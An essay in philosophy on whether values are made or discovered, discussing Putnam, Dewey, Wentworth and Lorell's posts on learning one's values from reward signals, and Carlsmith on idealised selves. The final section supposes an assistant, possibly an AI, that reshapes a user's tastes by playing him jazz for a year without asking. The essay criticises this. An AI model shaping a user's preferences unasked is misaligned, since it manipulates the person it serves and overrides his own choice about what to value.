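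Kirwin removes one objection to realism fairly convincingly, and she is explicit that she is not arguing for realism itself. If two of Sartre's pupils had faced this choice and one had gone while the other stayed, a realist could say that each was responding to something valuable, and that one of them was more sensitive to what he owed his mother.

It is less clear how Kirwin's model helps Sartre's student, who already sees the value of both options well. Kirwin doubts that every comparison between values has a definite answer, so she could agree with Sartre that nothing settled what the student should do. But she would reject Sartre's view that the student's choice gives one of the options its value. On her view, both were valuable before the student was born, and his choice determined only which one he would pursue.

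### Making solutions and discovering which are better

In "Are Values Made or Discovered?", a chapter of his 2002 book, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the question in the title offers a false choice. Following the American pragmatist John Dewey, he answered that people make ways of dealing with problems and then discover which are better and which are worse. For example, an engineer designs a bridge, but she doesn't decide whether it stays up.

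Dewey thought that people should treat a moral problem as something to investigate. On this view, the student's mistake might have been to accept the two options as he found them. He could have asked whether an aunt could move in with his mother, or whether he could fight the occupation from Paris. He would then be making a new course of action and testing it by its consequences, including what it taught him about his own aims. But a single person who has to decide within a month can't test much. A country can compare different pensions for soldiers' mothers over decades, but if the student went to England, he could not go back and see what would have happened if he had stayed.

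The student has no agreed standard for judging which solution is better, whereas everyone involved in building a bridge knows it has to carry traffic. If his mother is miserable but he helps to free a village, we can't say whether his solution worked until we know how much each result matters, which is what he was trying to decide.

Putnam denied that facts can be separated from values. Even physicists have to decide which theories are simple, coherent and plausible, and he regarded these as value judgements. As Faerna (2008) notes in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, Putnam admits that we can justify the standards of science only by using them. They lead us to beliefs that count as good by those same standards, and he says that this is justification enough for most of us. Faerna thinks the same is true of moral standards. A community that values personal loyalty above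 everything will find that its solutions work well because they preserve loyalty, and a community that values the nation above everything will be just as satisfied with different solutions.

Putnam thought people should respond to such conflicts by continuing to discuss, experiment and correct themselves, cooperatively and democratically. Faerna asks whether this does more than state the values that democratic communities already share. He compares it with the view of Charles Stevenson, who separated disagreements in belief from disagreements in attitude. Stevenson held that evidence can resolve disagreements in belief, but that two people might agree about every fact and still have opposed attitudes, and then only persuasion is left. Putnam would not accept that any moral dispute is beyond reason. Yet when two communities share too few standards, it is hard to see what Putnam's method offers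 that Stevenson's does not.

The circularity is less of a problem than it sounds, because following a standard can defeat the standard's own aim. Suppose a society values family honour and requires sons to avenge their dead brothers. After three generations of killings, families may have no sons left to carry on the name, and people who care only about honour could discover that vengeance is a bad way of protecting it. Although they made the custom, its failure would be a fact, and they would be wrong to deny it. This argument doesn't cover standards that never defeat their own aims. A society could treat a powerless minority cruelly for centuries without frustrating any aim that its rulers cared about. We can say that it failed to find a better way of living only if we count the minority's suffering as a failure, which it isn't by the rulers' standards.

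What Putnam meant by discovery also depends on his view of truth. Salis explains in *Putnam's Alethic Pluralism and the Fact-Value Dichotomy* that Putnam came to think truth works differently in different areas. "The frog is on the log" is true if it corresponds to how things are, whereas "the death penalty is wrong" is true if we would be warranted in asserting it. Salis sees a tension here, because Putnam had argued that facts and values are too entangled to separate, yet he needs to separate factual from ethical statements to apply different notions of truth to them. Putnam could reply that he rejected only a deep metaphysical division and kept an everyday distinction. But if ethical truth is warranted assertibility, discovering that one solution is better means discovering that our standards support it. A realist like Kirwin wants more than this, since she thinks the standards themselves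 can leave out something valuable.

Suppose the student went to England, spent two years filling in forms, and came home to find that his mother had died alone in the first winter. He would have discovered much about the consequences of his choice, and by the standards he had when he left, he might well conclude that he should have stayed. But his standards might have changed, so that having served at all, even in an office, mattered more to him than her loneliness. Which choice was better would then depend on whether he judged by his earlier or later standards, as it does for Voorhoeve's artist who becomes a banker.

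## Harry Potter: learning facts about something invented

If Sartre's student came home from England caring more about having served than about his mother's loneliness, he might say that he had changed, or that he had finally learned what mattered to him. In two online posts from 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell suggested how to distinguish a change in someone's values from learning what those values are. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want.

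Their first post argues that people hold beliefs about their own values and revise them in response to evidence. Someone who says "I thought I wanted that job, but it was pretty dull" admits she was wrong about what she wanted. A dog that stops begging because nobody feeds it has adapted its behaviour, but it need not have any beliefs about its own values.

Evidence is about how things are and values are about how things ought to be, so it is not obvious what could count as evidence about values. Wentworth and Lorell's answer is that people treat the brain's reward signals, which are roughly how good or bad something feels, as evidence. The signals are not themselves the person's values, just as a thermometer reading is not the temperature.

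### Eating ant larvae

The main example is a plate of escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries them, enjoys the taste, and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him they are ant larvae. He pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and thinks less of them. Someone else says they are very healthy. This gives him no particular feeling, but he already believes he values health, so his opinion of escamoles goes up again. Finally, he reflects that putting any insect in his mouth would disgust him, and decides not to take the disgust too seriously.

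In the last step he *explains away* the signal. Lorell compares this to seeing a wet pavement and then noticing that the sprinklers are on, which makes rain a less likely cause. Suppose the man starts with a probability of 0.3 that escamoles go against his values. Suppose also that he would feel disgust with probability 0.9 if they do and 0.1 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the disgust raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. But if he knows he has a reflex against eating insects, he might expect disgust with probability 0.95 if escamoles go against his values and 0.9 if they don't. The disgust then raises the probability only from 0.3 to about 0.31.

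One commenter found the idea that people discover their values as strange as Socrates' theory that learning is remembering. If you try something and it disappoints you, the commenter wrote, you have learned about that thing rather than about your values. The commenter also argued that a teenager who outgrows an ideal has matured, as wine does in a barrel, and that in neither case was the maturity there from the start.

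Another commenter replied that the man did not value escamoles before he ate them, but already had a way of forming values that would have led him to like them in most ordinary circumstances. If so, even though his preference was new, he learned something about himself as well as about the food, as the woman with the celeriac soup did.

The objection is weaker when someone already knows all about the thing. Wentworth and Lorell describe a person who thinks he values power even at some cost to others. When the chance comes, he feels far more squeamish about stepping on people than he expected. He always knew people would get hurt, so only his own reaction surprised him.

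### An object that exists only on a screen

If the man had a belief about his values, the belief should be about something. The second post, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, describes an imaginary television showing a strange object called a squirgle. Computer code generated the video, and the squirgle does not exist outside it. A viewer can still predict that a shiny spot will reappear when the squirgle turns round, or notice a scratch she had missed. Similarly, Harry Potter does not exist outside the stories, but a reader can learn that he has a scar shaped like lightning, and can be wrong about it.

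(Wentworth and Lorell don't need to say that characters are abstract objects, as some philosophers say sonatas are. They claim only that the words and pictures represent something, and that nothing in the physical world answers to it.)

On their account, the squirgle is a *thing* because describing one object and the angles from which it appears takes far fewer words than describing every frame of the video separately. Similarly, a person has values to the extent that we can summarise many of her reward signals compactly, as if one consistent valuation had produced them. They acknowledge that this is an empirical claim. If someone's signals were too chaotic to summarise this way, a sceptic would be right to deny that she had any values to learn about.

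### One valuation or two

The same idea provides a test for whether someone's values have changed. The squirgle has changed if the screen shows one squirgle early on and a different one later. But if a viewer notices a feathery patch and then finds it in the earlier frames too, only her beliefs have changed. Likewise, a person's values have changed if an earlier and a later valuation together summarise her signals better than a single valuation does. The post gives ageing and pregnancy as examples of real change, because they alter the signals themselves over a long period. The squeamish person's values didn't change, because that person would have felt squeamish all along.

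Suppose a woman scores how things feel from −10 to 10. She went to ten loud parties in her twenties, which scored 8 each, and ten in her fifties, which scored 2 each. She also had ten chances to gain power in each of those decades. Nine of the early chances and five of the later ones were harmless and scored 8 each. The others meant pushing out a colleague and scored −4 each. The length of a summary is the number of values, dates and exceptions it has to mention.

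| | Summary with one valuation | Summary with two valuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | 11 items: a value of 8 and ten exceptions | 3 items: 8, then 2, and the date of the change |
| Power | 2 items: 8 if harmless, −4 if it hurts a colleague | 5 items: the same two values twice, and a date |

Two valuations give a shorter summary than one for parties, so her values there changed. A single valuation gives the shorter summary for power, so if she used to think that power was worth 8 to her however much it harmed other people, she was wrong about its worth to her even in her twenties.

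But the test can give a verdict where there is no evidence. Suppose that all ten early chances were harmless. One valuation still needs only 2 items. Two valuations need 4, because the earlier one can now be simply that power is worth 8. The test's verdict is therefore that she was squeamish all along, although she may have been ruthless at twenty-five and softened later. The answer depends on how she would have felt if she had pushed out a colleague at twenty-five, and we can't learn that from a summary of the signals she actually had.

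A commenter raises another difficulty with an example from Steve Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI. Rats find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it, and then they find it rewarding. The commenter thinks saying that the rats always valued keeping their bodies in balance is more illuminating than saying that they went from disliking salt to valuing it. The reply under the post is that this depends on which summary is better. If a rat runs short of salt and recovers five times, a list of its changing values needs two values and ten dates, while the rule "good when short of salt, bad otherwise" needs only the two values.

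This reply creates a problem for the parties example. "Worth 8 to the young and 2 to the old" also has only two values. If a valuation can depend on how much salt is in the rat, it is unclear why it can't also depend on the woman's age. If it can, ageing never changed her values. Economists can likewise treat anyone's tastes as fixed by including dates in the options.

There may be a principled difference between ageing and running short of salt. The idea that a rat wants to keep its body in balance predicts when it will seek water, food and warmth as well as salt, so it shortens the description of many signals. "She likes whatever suits her age" predicts nothing until we separately find out what suits each age. If this is right, ageing usually counts as a change of values and running short of salt does not. But the answer depends on how much of her life we summarise and in what terms, and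 people could reasonably disagree about both.

### Signals that somebody else shaped

Upbringing also shapes a person's signals. One commenter imagines growing up among children with a puritan work ethic and learning to feel good about dutiful work. If the same child's parents had encouraged puzzles instead, the child would have learned to feel good about solving problems. In either case, the adult's signals might fit a single valuation perfectly from the age of twenty onwards. By the posts' test, the adult would then be finding values that were already there, even though upbringing had made them. The commenter worries that people can still nudge us like this as adults, and that looking back we may not know whether we endorse the result.

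Wentworth and Lorell allow that some signals are unreliable. If half the television screen turns blue, the viewer assumes the set has broken, not that half the squirgle has become a blue square. They think people should treat the rush from a drug as a similarly unreliable signal.

A commenter objects that some users say they love the drug. They get the same rush as someone who feels that the drug has hijacked her, but they like the idea of themselves pursuing it and she doesn't. If that is the difference, people already rely on what they endorse when they decide which signals to trust, rather than first discovering which signals are faulty and then working out their values.

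The posts' examples raise the same doubt. The man with the escamoles discounts his disgust as a reflex, while the person who wanted power takes his squeamishness as a sign of what he really values. The person who wanted power could instead have said that evolution gave him a reflex against conflict, which he should ignore in pursuing power. Further evidence might help. If the first man is just as disgusted by a sweet shaped like an ant, his disgust probably doesn't track anything he cares about. If the second man's squeamishness disappears whenever he learns that nobody will be hurt, it seems to be about the harm. But he could accept this and still regard his concern about harm as a weakness.

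### The missing author

One commenter was surprised that the second post never used the word "author". Harry Potter makes no sense without J. K. Rowling, and the commenter thought reward signals must have authors too. The nervous system produces them, the genome largely builds the nervous system, and evolution produced the genome.

The reply distinguishes the Harry in Rowling's head from the Harry in the books. The two are probably much alike, but what evolution "intended" may differ a great deal from what it produced. On this view, a person's values are what the signals actually show, whatever the signals were for. This sensibly answers the question of which Harry we should study, but it doesn't address the fact that an author can write more.

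A reader who finished the first Harry Potter book in 1997 could learn from it that Harry had a scar, but not whom he would marry. Rowling may have had a plan, but she could have changed it at any time before she published the last book in 2007, which shows him married to Ginny Weasley. No reader can discover what Harry had for breakfast on his fourth birthday unless someone writes it. Someone writing the next book could decide such details without getting them wrong, but would contradict the earlier books by saying that Harry never had a scar.

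People are both readers and authors of their own values. A woman of fifty who looks back on how she felt about her colleagues and parties is like a reader, and she can make mistakes. But what she has felt so far may not settle how much she would care about a grandchild or a garden. If it doesn't, and she takes up gardening, she helps to settle the question herself, as an author would. She wasn't wrong about it before, because it had no answer yet.

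She has less control than a novelist, though. Rowling could make it true that Harry loved Ginny by writing it, but the woman can plant roses for a year and still find them dull. She chooses what to do, but her body supplies the signals, as if she were writing with a partner whose sentences she could not predict or delete.

Another commenter imagines that she loses all feeling but receives a device that lets her program any reward signals she likes. If she made the video herself, the commenter asks, what could she learn about the squirgle by watching it? The reply is that she would still remember roughly what she valued and could use this to restore her old signals. A mind that had never had any values would have no reason to program one set of signals over another. This explains how she might get her old values back, but not what she should do about questions those values never covered. If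 she consulted the signals on those questions, she would learn only what she had just decided.

### Consulting an idealised self

One might hope that even the unwritten parts have an answer, which is what the woman would care about if she knew everything relevant and had thought it through carefully. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the name "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. On this view, the idealised self makes the thing valuable by valuing it, rather than detecting a value that was already there.

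The view makes good sense of some mistakes in which people are wrong by standards that seem to be their own. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a man wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot built by aliens. In another, a woman feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend.

These cases are easy because we can guess what each person would think after learning one fact. An idealised self would have to learn much more. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines, for reasons he cannot explain to the present Carlsmith. This galactic self insists that choosing a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a terrible mistake. He may see something precious, or he may have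 gone badly astray.

Carlsmith thinks that people have no complete list of their values in their heads, only a jumble of conflicting feelings, habits and opinions. Idealisation is supposed to turn the jumble into a list, so there is nothing independent to check the result against. If people already had a complete list, we could check the galactic self against it, but we could also just read the list and would not need the galactic self.

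Different processes may also produce different lists. Suppose a novel with no false statements turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. An idealised version of her who reads it could end up with different values from one who doesn't. Even if both versions eventually read every book, the one who read this novel first might judge all the others by it. This is Carlsmith's worry about *indeterminacy*. More information doesn't obviously remove it, because someone who knows every fact still has to decide how to weigh her conflicting desires.

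If she picks the process she now thinks best, she is relying on an opinion about how to reflect that may be as mistaken as any other, and she may be torn about which process is best. Asking which process she would pick after being idealised is circular, like telling people who disagree about voting systems to settle it by a vote under the best system. It also isn't enough that a process leads people to approve of it afterwards, because the sect's training did that too.

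She might add safeguards by having ten copies of herself think for a thousand years and another ten check every step. But there seems to be no reason to use ten copies rather than a hundred, or to leave the checkers unchecked.

Carlsmith's remaining objection is that the view makes people too passive. Suppose the woman already has full information and asks what she should do. On this view, she should do whatever she would do with full information. Since she has it, she checks what she would do and finds that she would try to do what she should. At some point she has to make a decision without copying it from anyone else, including a better version of herself.

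Carlsmith concludes that we partly create ourselves, and can't leave all of this to the end of an ideal process. A friend of his was upset to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, Harry Potter's enemy. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self and the process that led to it.

He still thinks that some choices would be mistakes for him. Devoting himself to eating bricks would be one, because hardly any plausible version of him would do it, even if his better selves disagree about much else. He suggests consulting these selves as advisers and sometimes overruling them. He borrows the contrast between active and passive from Ruth Chang, and admits that he hasn't worked out how a choice that conforms to no standard differs from an arbitrary one. This is a large gap, because without an answer, the friend's rejection of Voldemort could look like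 just another preference the friend happens to have.

### Small steps and temporary theories

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, agreed in a comment that the idealised self fails as a definition of what is good but thought it useful as a rule of thumb. Rather than jump straight to a galactic brain, he would begin with a slightly improved version of himself, such as one who does not have to spend his time fending off catastrophe. Each version could then choose the next improvement.

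Christiano also conceded that the method loses much of its value once it has fixed the most obvious problems, and that even its first steps involve value judgements. A person's desires compete, and a change in her situation can strengthen some relative to others. If a tired nurse gets a year to rest and think, she may understand her life better, but she may also come to care less about being needed on the ward.

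Wei Dai suggested that we could accept the view as a placeholder until we understand what morality is. Similarly, people who were confused about mathematics could once have said that they should believe whatever an idealised mathematician would believe. That would have been circular, but not bad advice. Carlsmith replied that he used to find this attractive, because reflecting as well as you can seems wise whichever theory is true. But he had come to doubt that "reflecting as well as you can" describes one definite process.

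Dai's comparison is most helpful if there is something to discover. An ideal mathematician believes that 7 is prime because it is prime, and a proof would show that 7 is prime even if she disagreed. Carlsmith is sceptical of values that exist independently of us, partly because realists struggle to explain how our beliefs would match them. Dai considers this weak evidence against such values, because people may not be clever enough yet to find the explanation. He may be right, but until they find it, we can't use the placeholder to decide which idealised self to follow.

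Their exchange about status shows how much this matters. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see how small a part of the world he is, and he expects it to care less about how Joe Carlsmith is doing. Dai asked what the ghost should do with its initial desire for status, and saw no reason to imagine his own idealised self losing interest in it. Someone who loves status could just as well imagine a ghost that had seen all of history and admired the winners.

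### What a helper may do

A helper who acts for someone else has to take a position on these questions. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), distinguish a person's informed preferences from genuine changes in her values. Suppose a man asks his assistant, human or artificial, for a ticket to hear a pianist, not knowing that she has cancelled. The assistant can safely assume that he would not want the ticket if he knew, and at most it needs to tell him and check.

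Suppose the assistant predicts that if it plays him jazz every morning, he will love jazz within a year and be glad of it. This is not information about what he wants now. The assistant might predict just as confidently that a year of military marches would make him love marches and be glad of that, so if it went ahead with either plan, it would be choosing his tastes for him. If he had said he wanted to learn to love jazz, playing it would be ordinary help, like the help Callard's student gets from her teacher.

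Even if the assistant only books what he liked last year, it will influence him by keeping his tastes narrower than they might have been. Its influence is also likely to be greatest where he has no firm view. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that choices change weak and uncertain preferences most often, and this applies to the evenings when he says he doesn't mind what he does. A helpful suggestion is most welcome on those evenings, but it is also most likely to create the preference it appears to satisfy.

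The assistant could not solve the problem by deferring to his idealised self either, because he would have to choose the process of idealisation. One of Carlsmith's readers adds that someone with no settled convictions risks little by such deference, but someone who already cares deeply about a cause could stop caring about it because of the more or less arbitrary outcome of a process she never chose.

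So the assistant should tell the man how it expects jazz to affect him, and ask him before it starts. If it waits until the year is over, it will already have influenced his answer.
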